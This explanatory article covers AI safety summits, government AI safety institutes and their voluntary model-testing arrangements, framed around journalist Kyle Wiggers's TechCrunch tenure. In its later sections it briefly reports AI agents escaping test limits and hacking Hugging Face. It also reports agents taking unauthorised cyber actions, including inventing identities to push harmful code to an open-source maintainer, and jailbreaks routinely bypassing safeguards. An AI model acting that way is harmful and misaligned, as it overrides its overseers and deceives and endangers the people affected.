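# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on AI safety summits and government AI safety institutes

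## Who is Kyle Wiggers, and what did he report about the summits and institutes?

Kyle Wiggers is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the US news site TechCrunch from March 2022 to June 2025. During those years, governments held the first three international summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Wiggers wrote about the US institute in October 2024. This account of his coverage relies on sources other than his own articles, and those sources contain far more about his career than about what he wrote on these subjects.

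Wiggers graduated from Ohio University. He worked as a search-optimisation editor at the website Fatherly and wrote for Digital Trends and several gadget blogs, including Android Police and XDA Developers. He was also a senior staff writer on AI at VentureBeat, a technology news site. Chris Roush covered his later moves for the trade site Talking Biz News. Wiggers's first day at TechCrunch was 28 March 2022 (Roush, 2022, *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*). He started as a senior reporter and became AI editor three years later (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). He held that post for about three months. On 6 June 2025, Roush reported that Wiggers would leave the following week for a communications job (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*).

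### His coverage

The article most firmly attributed to Wiggers is "The US AI Safety Institute stands on shaky ground", dated 22 October 2024, when the institute was almost a year old and a presidential election was two weeks away. The headline suggests that the institute's future was uncertain, but none of the sources used here describes the article's contents. It is therefore unclear what the article argues, whom Wiggers interviewed, or whether other writers used it.

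Other TechCrunch journalists covered the same events. Ingrid Lunden, not Wiggers, wrote the site's main report on the Bletchley summit, according to a news index. Wiggers became AI editor only in March 2025, a month after the Paris meeting, so his editorship is no reason to credit him with colleagues' summit stories.

### AI safety institutes

The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are hard to assess because they have so many uses. For example, a model that helps a programmer find a flaw in a company's software may also help an intruder exploit it.

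Much of an institute's work is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks, including some that bear on serious misuse, and measuring what it can do. Pre-deployment testing, done before a model's public release, gives the developer a chance to correct faults before customers encounter them, but it requires the developer's cooperation. For example, the US institute, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements set out a framework for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

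Institutes can also supply tools for others. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, an open-source platform for testing things such as a model's reasoning and autonomy. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, the aim was to make it easier for a wide range of groups to develop evaluations. Outside researchers could then build tests without first writing the underlying software.

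The UK and US institutes both date from November 2023, but they began with different resources. The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government founded that April with an initial budget of £100 million. The US institute was founded within days of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, and was allocated $10 million in March 2024. That was a small sum for a body dealing with many of the world's largest AI companies, and NIST itself had long been underfunded.

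Other governments also built institutes, some inside existing organisations. Japan founded one in February 2024, which has employed about 23 people. In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute, with funding of S$10 million a year. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024. Canada committed C$50 million over five years, and South Korea planned to employ at least 30 people.

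A government AI safety institute is usually not a regulator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, explains that ministers created the UK institute without legislation and that it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. It therefore depends on companies for access to the models it is meant to examine, and it has no recourse if they stop cooperating.

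The European Union's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network as the institutes, has much stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and require corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global annual turnover.

### International AI summits

The summits are political meetings of heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers. Governments usually use them to issue a joint declaration, which records what the signatories are willing to say together but does not give an institute legal powers over a company, since that would take legislation.

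The first, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 29 governments and executives from a handful of AI companies attended, and the UK launched its institute there. In *Our First Year*, an account of the institute's early work, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, recalled the leaders' conclusion that powerful AI could have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm."

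South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, where governments agreed to connect their institutes in an international network. The third, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was much larger, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including representatives of civil society. Its title, the AI Action Summit, no longer included the word "safety", and its programme gave more attention to economic opportunity.

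Wiggers worked at TechCrunch throughout the first three summits. He left in June 2025, within days of the US government's decision to rename its institute and eight months before India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi.

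## How did the summits move from safety to adoption?

None of the summits produced a treaty or any legal duty for governments or companies. At Bletchley, governments concentrated on the dangers of the most capable models, and in Seoul, companies promised to set limits for themselves. In Paris, most of the agenda concerned access to AI, energy, jobs and growth. The New Delhi summit continued in that direction a year later.

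| Summit | Who took part | What they agreed | What it asked of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | About 150 people, representing 28 countries, the EU, companies, universities and civil society | A declaration on AI risks; a smaller group's plan for testing models | Joint research; company support for independent testing of new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU, by video; ministers from a larger group; companies | Safety commitments by 16 companies; a plan for a network of institutes; a ministers' statement on severe risks | Published safety frameworks, and no release of models whose risks a company cannot reduce |
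| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | A statement by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US or UK | No specific duties for AI developers |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Heads of state, company executives and policymakers | A declaration that about 90 countries and organisations endorsed, including the US and UK | Voluntary principles |

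### Bletchley and the frontier

The UK kept the first summit small, counting about 150 representatives in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, acknowledges that AI already affects housing, employment and justice, and that it raises problems of bias and privacy. Its strongest language is about frontier models, which the signatories feared people would deliberately misuse and developers would fail to control. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

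The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies to deal with them. Their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", they added, so a government could sign without changing any of its laws. The scientific work produced a result sooner. The countries present backed a report on the state of the science, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it.

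China and the United States both signed the declaration, so the two largest AI powers had accepted the same description of the danger, including the possibility of catastrophic harm. Because the declaration required so little, China's signature is better evidence of shared concern than of any intention to act. China did not join the more practical agreement of the following day. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government listed the participants as ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Those governments planned to invest in their own ability to test models before and after release, "depending on their circumstances". The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

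Some participants wanted to go much further. They suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Others proposed that governments start testing models during training. The participants left these ideas for the Korean and French summits. They also disagreed about whether present harms, such as discrimination and false information, were as urgent as the risks of future models, and this disagreement came up again in Paris.

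### Seoul and the companies' commitments

Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included most of the leading American developers, as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

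*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, sets out a procedure for companies. Each company sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It assesses its models against those thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If the risk is too high, the company applies mitigations, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. If the mitigations are not enough, the company does not develop or deploy the model "at all".

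For example, a company might set a threshold at substantial help for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. If its tests showed a new model giving such help, and users could easily get around the model's refusals, the company would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model.

The company judges itself at each of these steps. It chooses the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether its mitigations work. It may keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. It may also change its approach if it explains why. The text contains no penalty for breaking the commitments. Bengio welcomed them but said that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

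The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the original sixteen by 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later listed twelve developers with published policies. The list includes ten of the sixteen original signatories but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai, although some of these may have published documents that METR did not count. The commitments seem to have changed what many large developers disclose, but signatories that did less faced no formal consequence.

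On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their two examples of capabilities that could cross a threshold were meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without human help. China attended in person but did not sign. The ministers wanted proposals ready to discuss in France. Shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard for judging the companies' own limits.

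### The network of institutes

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) was the agreement to connect the institutes. In it, ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". In *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, the UK government described this more firmly as a commitment to work together to launch one. The signatories hoped to make their testing methods compatible and listed steps they might take, such as sharing information about models and monitoring harmful incidents.

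The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, by which time Kenya had joined. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not separate members, though the European Commission was a member. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members could run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, but only "as appropriate", so each kept control over what it disclosed.

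In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members stayed the same, and the UK became coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK institute, said the focus would be on rigorous and practical ways to test advanced AI, which had been one of the network's aims from the beginning. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the members later met in Seoul to continue work on best practice in evaluation.

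### Paris and the change of subject

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The organisers promised "a week of tangible action" in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, along with 50 projects that would show AI serving the public interest. They wanted to demystify the technology and give people a say in its design. They had involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations.

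The final statement reflects this wider purpose in its six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Participants announced a platform to support public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also discussed AI's energy use, which earlier summits had not.

The statement lists safety mainly as one of several qualities that AI should have. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments "launched there", but they did not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm, or adopt the shared thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. China and India signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

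In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the British government's reasons for not signing. The government agreed with much of the statement, she wrote, but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and too little on national security. The UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to identify anything in the statement with which the government disagreed. That is consistent with the official explanation, since the government was objecting to omissions, although declining to sign did nothing to fill them. Days after declining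 to sign, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. The best guide to them is Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. He also questioned the motives of those who ask for rules, saying that they are often companies that already lead the market. Governments, he said, should consider whether a safety regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but would depend on reliable power plants and chip factories.

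Vance had a fair point about incumbents. A large company can absorb the cost of a rule that would ruin a small competitor, so its support for the rule is weak evidence that the rule is good. But a company that profits from a safety measure may still be right about the danger. Vance's main examples of burdensome regulation were the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its data protection law, the GDPR. Both were only loosely related to the subject of the earlier summits. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and covered only frontier models, which few small firms build.

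### The dispute over Paris

In a statement from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity." His main concern was time, because he thought AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on economic disruption, and on security risks, including terrorists using AI to make weapons and powerful systems acting outside human control. Amodei welcomed the companies' safety plans but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and to help outside evaluators measure the dangers.

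Vance had told governments to distrust requests for regulation from companies like Amodei's. Although the two men reached different conclusions, both wanted to stop authoritarian governments from gaining power through AI, and both saw control over chips as part of the answer.

Many civil society groups shared Amodei's disappointment. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley objected that leaders in Paris preferred to talk about accelerating AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign a declaration it considered vague and unambitious. Loss of human control did come up in Paris, but at side events.

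Other critics were glad to hear less about catastrophe. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also called the meeting a missed opportunity, though for global governance, but they welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of Bletchley, which they thought had centred on existential threats. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, directors of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, were pleased that the sustainability of AI had become an issue in international politics. They were scathing about the "billion-dollar promises" and the "Big Tech party beats" that surrounded the event. Spending more of the summit on frontier models would have satisfied Amodei, but it would not have addressed their complaint about the industry's presence.

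Business groups and advocates of light regulation were more positive, especially about Vance. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his rejection of precautionary rules in favour of entrepreneurship. For the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called his remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, approved for a different reason, telling the summit that its focus on action was "exactly what we need right now". President Macron of France continued to defend regulation. Supporting wider adoption of AI therefore did not always mean opposing rules.

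The Paris statement supports the complaint that governments had neglected frontier risk, at least compared with what they had planned in Seoul. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how soon one expects dangerous capabilities to arrive. Someone who expects them as soon as Amodei does would see a year spent on other subjects as a serious loss, while someone more worried about energy use, jobs or unequal access could reasonably see the new agenda as overdue.

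### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit, held in February 2026, was the first of the series in the Global South, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Investment was a large part of the event, and Nolan put the investment boost at $200 billion.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft of the declaration, dated 10 February. The draft opens with a Sanskrit principle, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the belief that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. The adopted version kept both ideas, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Indian state broadcaster said 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, and described their common aim as using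 AI for "economic growth and social good". Vikaspedia, an Indian public information portal, later gave the number as 91.

This time the United States and the United Kingdom both signed, as did China. The declaration consists of voluntary principles, according to *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Paris statement had imposed no binding duties either, so the voluntary terms alone cannot explain why the United States changed its position. The Trump administration may have found the Indian text easier to accept because of its emphasis on growth and respect for national sovereignty.

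The turn towards adoption continued after the French summit. Safety had been the reason for the meeting at Bletchley, but it was one of seven pillars in the New Delhi declaration. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists that pillar as secure and trusted AI. The others include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills development.

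## What did AI companies agree to let the institutes test?

In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that companies might not be keeping their promises to the UK institute. It was concerned by reports that the institute could not get access to some unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked the government to name any company that had refused. It also asked which models the institute had tested, what the institute had found and whether developers had changed anything as a result.

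The institute's account was more positive. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published the same month, its chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts could be true, since the institute could have tested one model early and still met several refusals. It was also hard to say what counted as a refusal. The companies at Bletchley had accepted that governments should have a role in testing, but the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* gives no terms of access, such as how early a company should provide a model or in what form.

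### The terms of British access

The arrangement began at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, before the Bletchley summit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test new models before release. The next month he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", and officials then had to work out what that meant.

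The government first asked for the models' weights, which would have let its researchers study the models' inner workings as well as their answers. The companies refused. Weights are their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have led others to ask for them too. Officials dropped the request when they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

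That left the models on the companies' computers, where employees might watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company could then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

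Some companies later went further. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early versions of Anthropic's safeguards, and the company used what they found to improve its defences.

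When the institute finds a problem, it tells the company, and the company decides what to do. In a 2023 statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government said the institute would not designate systems as "safe" or "hold responsibility for any release decisions".

The public often learns neither the results nor the company's response. TIME reported that the institute cites security and intellectual property as its reasons for withholding them. The government has also been reluctant to say which models the institute receives. In January 2026, the responsible minister was asked about early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government did not give "a running commentary". The MPs had asked for much the same information in 2024.

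### The American agreements

The US institute got its first agreements more than a year after the Downing Street meeting. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was working on an agreement to give the institute early access to its next foundation model, the general-purpose system on which OpenAI would build products. Within weeks, on 29 August, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

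Each company's memorandum covered access to new models and joint research on measuring and reducing their risks. NIST said the institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were voluntary, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted growing pressure for regulation, including in California. That pressure may have encouraged the companies to agree, because a voluntary agreement let them show that they accepted outside scrutiny without taking on a legal duty.

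### A joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK institutes soon tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. During a limited period of access before its release, they ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, the date of Wiggers's article on the US institute.

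They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The comparison helps show how much a release might change, since a new model that can do little more than those already available to the public probably adds little risk.

According to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the evaluations on practice tasks and looked for faults that might make the model seem less capable than it was. They corrected the prompts and the test software, then ran the full set.

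In many tasks, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, such as running a command. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next step. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of time.

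NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these results for cybersecurity and software:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% solved |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, from a set of 47 | UK | 36% solved | 29% solved |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement | US | 57% average | 48% average |
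| Software engineering | UK | 66% success | 64% success |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% success | 35% success |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the US cybersecurity test, Claude solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For Claude's score, that is about 7 percentage points.

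Claude's biology results depended on whether it could use software tools. The US institute tested it on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, and compared its scores with those of human experts. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than the experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With biology software, it outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

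The US institute tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The UK institute also used its own jailbreaks and found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards. Both institutes said these results were consistent with earlier research on other models, and that a company may have further protections against misuse.

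Anthropic received the findings before it released the model, but the public did not see them until 19 November, four weeks after the release. The institutes warned that their report did not indicate whether the model was safe or suitable for release.

They had good reason to be cautious, because they had little time and spent much less on each task than a human worker would have cost. A determined user with more time and money might get better results from the model. They had also designed their test agents to work particularly well with Claude, which may have exaggerated its lead over the OpenAI models. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model could do than of what it could not. Irving made the same point about the UK institute's work overall, telling TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

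The institutes later published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, which covered biology, cybersecurity and software but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

### New agreements in 2026

On 5 May 2026, the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported a spokesperson as saying the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

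The new agreements put more emphasis on national security. They support testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government may take part. Companies frequently provide models with some or all of their safeguards removed, which helps testers find out what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals.

By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models or say how many it had tested before release. The total does not show how often the institute found a serious problem or whether a company fixed one.

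### The White House and GPT-5.6

The following month, the US government went beyond testing. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials acted because the model's abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had been talking to the government earlier that spring about Claude Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities.

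OpenAI planned a limited release. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a couple of weeks later.

Under a voluntary agreement, a company lets an institute study a model, but the company alone decides when to release it and to whom. The White House was trying to influence that decision for GPT-5.6. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model, in Axios' words, although the institutes' work had never included approving models.

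OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously, even though it was not a legal order. Anthropic had recently revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. A company that ignores the White House may face much more serious consequences than the loss of some goodwill that follows from ignoring a testing institute.

This kind of pressure can delay a dangerous release, which an institute cannot do, but it is harder for outsiders to judge. Anyone can read how the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dispute their methods. But the administration had still not published its AI security framework in September 2026, when organisations on both the left and the right asked it to, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

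### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access let governments start testing quickly. In June 2023, the UK's technology department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and by October 2025 it had tested over 30 models, according to Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

If the institute had waited for legislation, it would have gone years without early access to models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reported that the British government agreed in January 2025 that it needed binding rules for the most powerful AI models and promised to consult on them shortly. In September 2026, the committee's chair was still asking whether voluntary commitments were sufficient, in a letter the House of Commons committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance*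 (2026). The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Testers can use Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, on public models without a special agreement. According to TIME, it became popular with businesses and other governments. In April 2024 the institute tested several publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks worked on them. But tests of public models come too late to affect the original release.

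### When access stops

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK institute test it. This had not happened before with an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The institute had particular reason to want this model because, weeks earlier, it had reported 19 unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving the previous version, Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the company's cyber safeguards. Ticong reported that Anthropic's own simulations suggested an improvement in the new version, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs,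 down from about 80%. An independent test before release could have checked this. It is unclear why Anthropic withheld the model.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American officials had tested them, according to reports cited by Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies". On 12 October, the British government said it had kept its early access after working with Washington. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but that the UK had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

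Voluntary access has therefore been a good way to build expertise, but it is an unreliable safeguard. A company can withhold the model that most needs testing, or allow the tests and release the model despite bad results. The institute also has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Irving acknowledged to TIME that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The institute has nonetheless published some unflattering findings.

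A British law could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, but it would not settle the dispute with Washington. Most of the leading developers are American, and a company caught between the two governments might launch in Britain late or not at all. The US Congress is better able to guarantee access, at least for the American institute.

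## Why did both institutes drop "safety" from their names, and what changed?

The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, and the American government did the same in June. Both wanted their institutes to focus on threats to national security. The Trump administration also complained of censorship and regulation. Both institutes kept testing frontier models. For the US institute, the more serious changes came in 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested and the White House began to manage it more directly.

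### The US institute in 2024

In 2024, the US institute was a small part of NIST with a $10 million allocation. The Commerce Department had set it up to help carry out President Biden's executive order, and no law required it to exist, so a later administration could close it or change its work without asking Congress.

Two bills would have made the U.S. institute more secure. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the first in April 2024. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the head of NIST to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" within a year. In the original version, the institute would have evaluated models, helped develop voluntary standards, and produced guidelines on subjects including privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

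In September 2024, two months before Trump won the election, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a House bill that left "safety" out of the new body's name. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* called it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, though it included safety among the center's purposes.

The House bill would have authorised $10 million for one year, about what the institute already had, and would have expired after six years. It would have given the center no power over companies, which would not have had to share any data with it. No government agency could have used the information they did share to regulate them. The bill's main benefit would have been to make the center harder to close.

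Neither bill became law. The House science committee approved its bill two days after the sponsors introduced it, which is the last step AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records. The Senate bill left committee on 18 December 2024, according to GovInfo's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), and lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. Both bills were still pending when TechCrunch published Wiggers's article about the institute in October.

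### The change of administration

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. This removed the policy the institute had been set up to serve, though it did not abolish the institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and none of the institute's staff were in the American delegation to the Paris summit that month.

The institute also came close to losing most of its employees. On Trump's first day, the government's personnel office suggested in a memo that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, most of whom have recently joined the civil service or changed jobs within it. Almost all of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new, Dean Ball wrote in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The personnel office later added that it was not directing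 agencies to dismiss anyone, and the mass dismissals at the institute did not happen. Some people have left since, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Ball wanted the Trump administration to keep the institute and give it more money. He argued that any government needs to know whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that rebuilding the institute's expertise later would waste effort. He also wrote that the institute's name had become a liability because, under Biden, "AI safety" had come to include bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks, which made the whole subject divisive. Many people in Washington believed that the institute was trying to censor AI or make it "woke", although Ball knew of nothing it had published that fitted that description.

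### The new name and mission

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. His complaint was an unfair description of the institute, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

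The statement gave the center six tasks. The table compares them with what the institute had been doing before.

| Area | Before June 2025 | Mission announced in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Research and guidance on AI safety | Guidelines on the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Work with companies | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
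| Risks to test | Biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign AI | Little published work | Evaluations of adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence; studies of international competition |
| Work with other agencies | A taskforce on national security testing | Joint evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office |
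| Work abroad | Shared testing methods through the international network | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; US dominance of AI standards |

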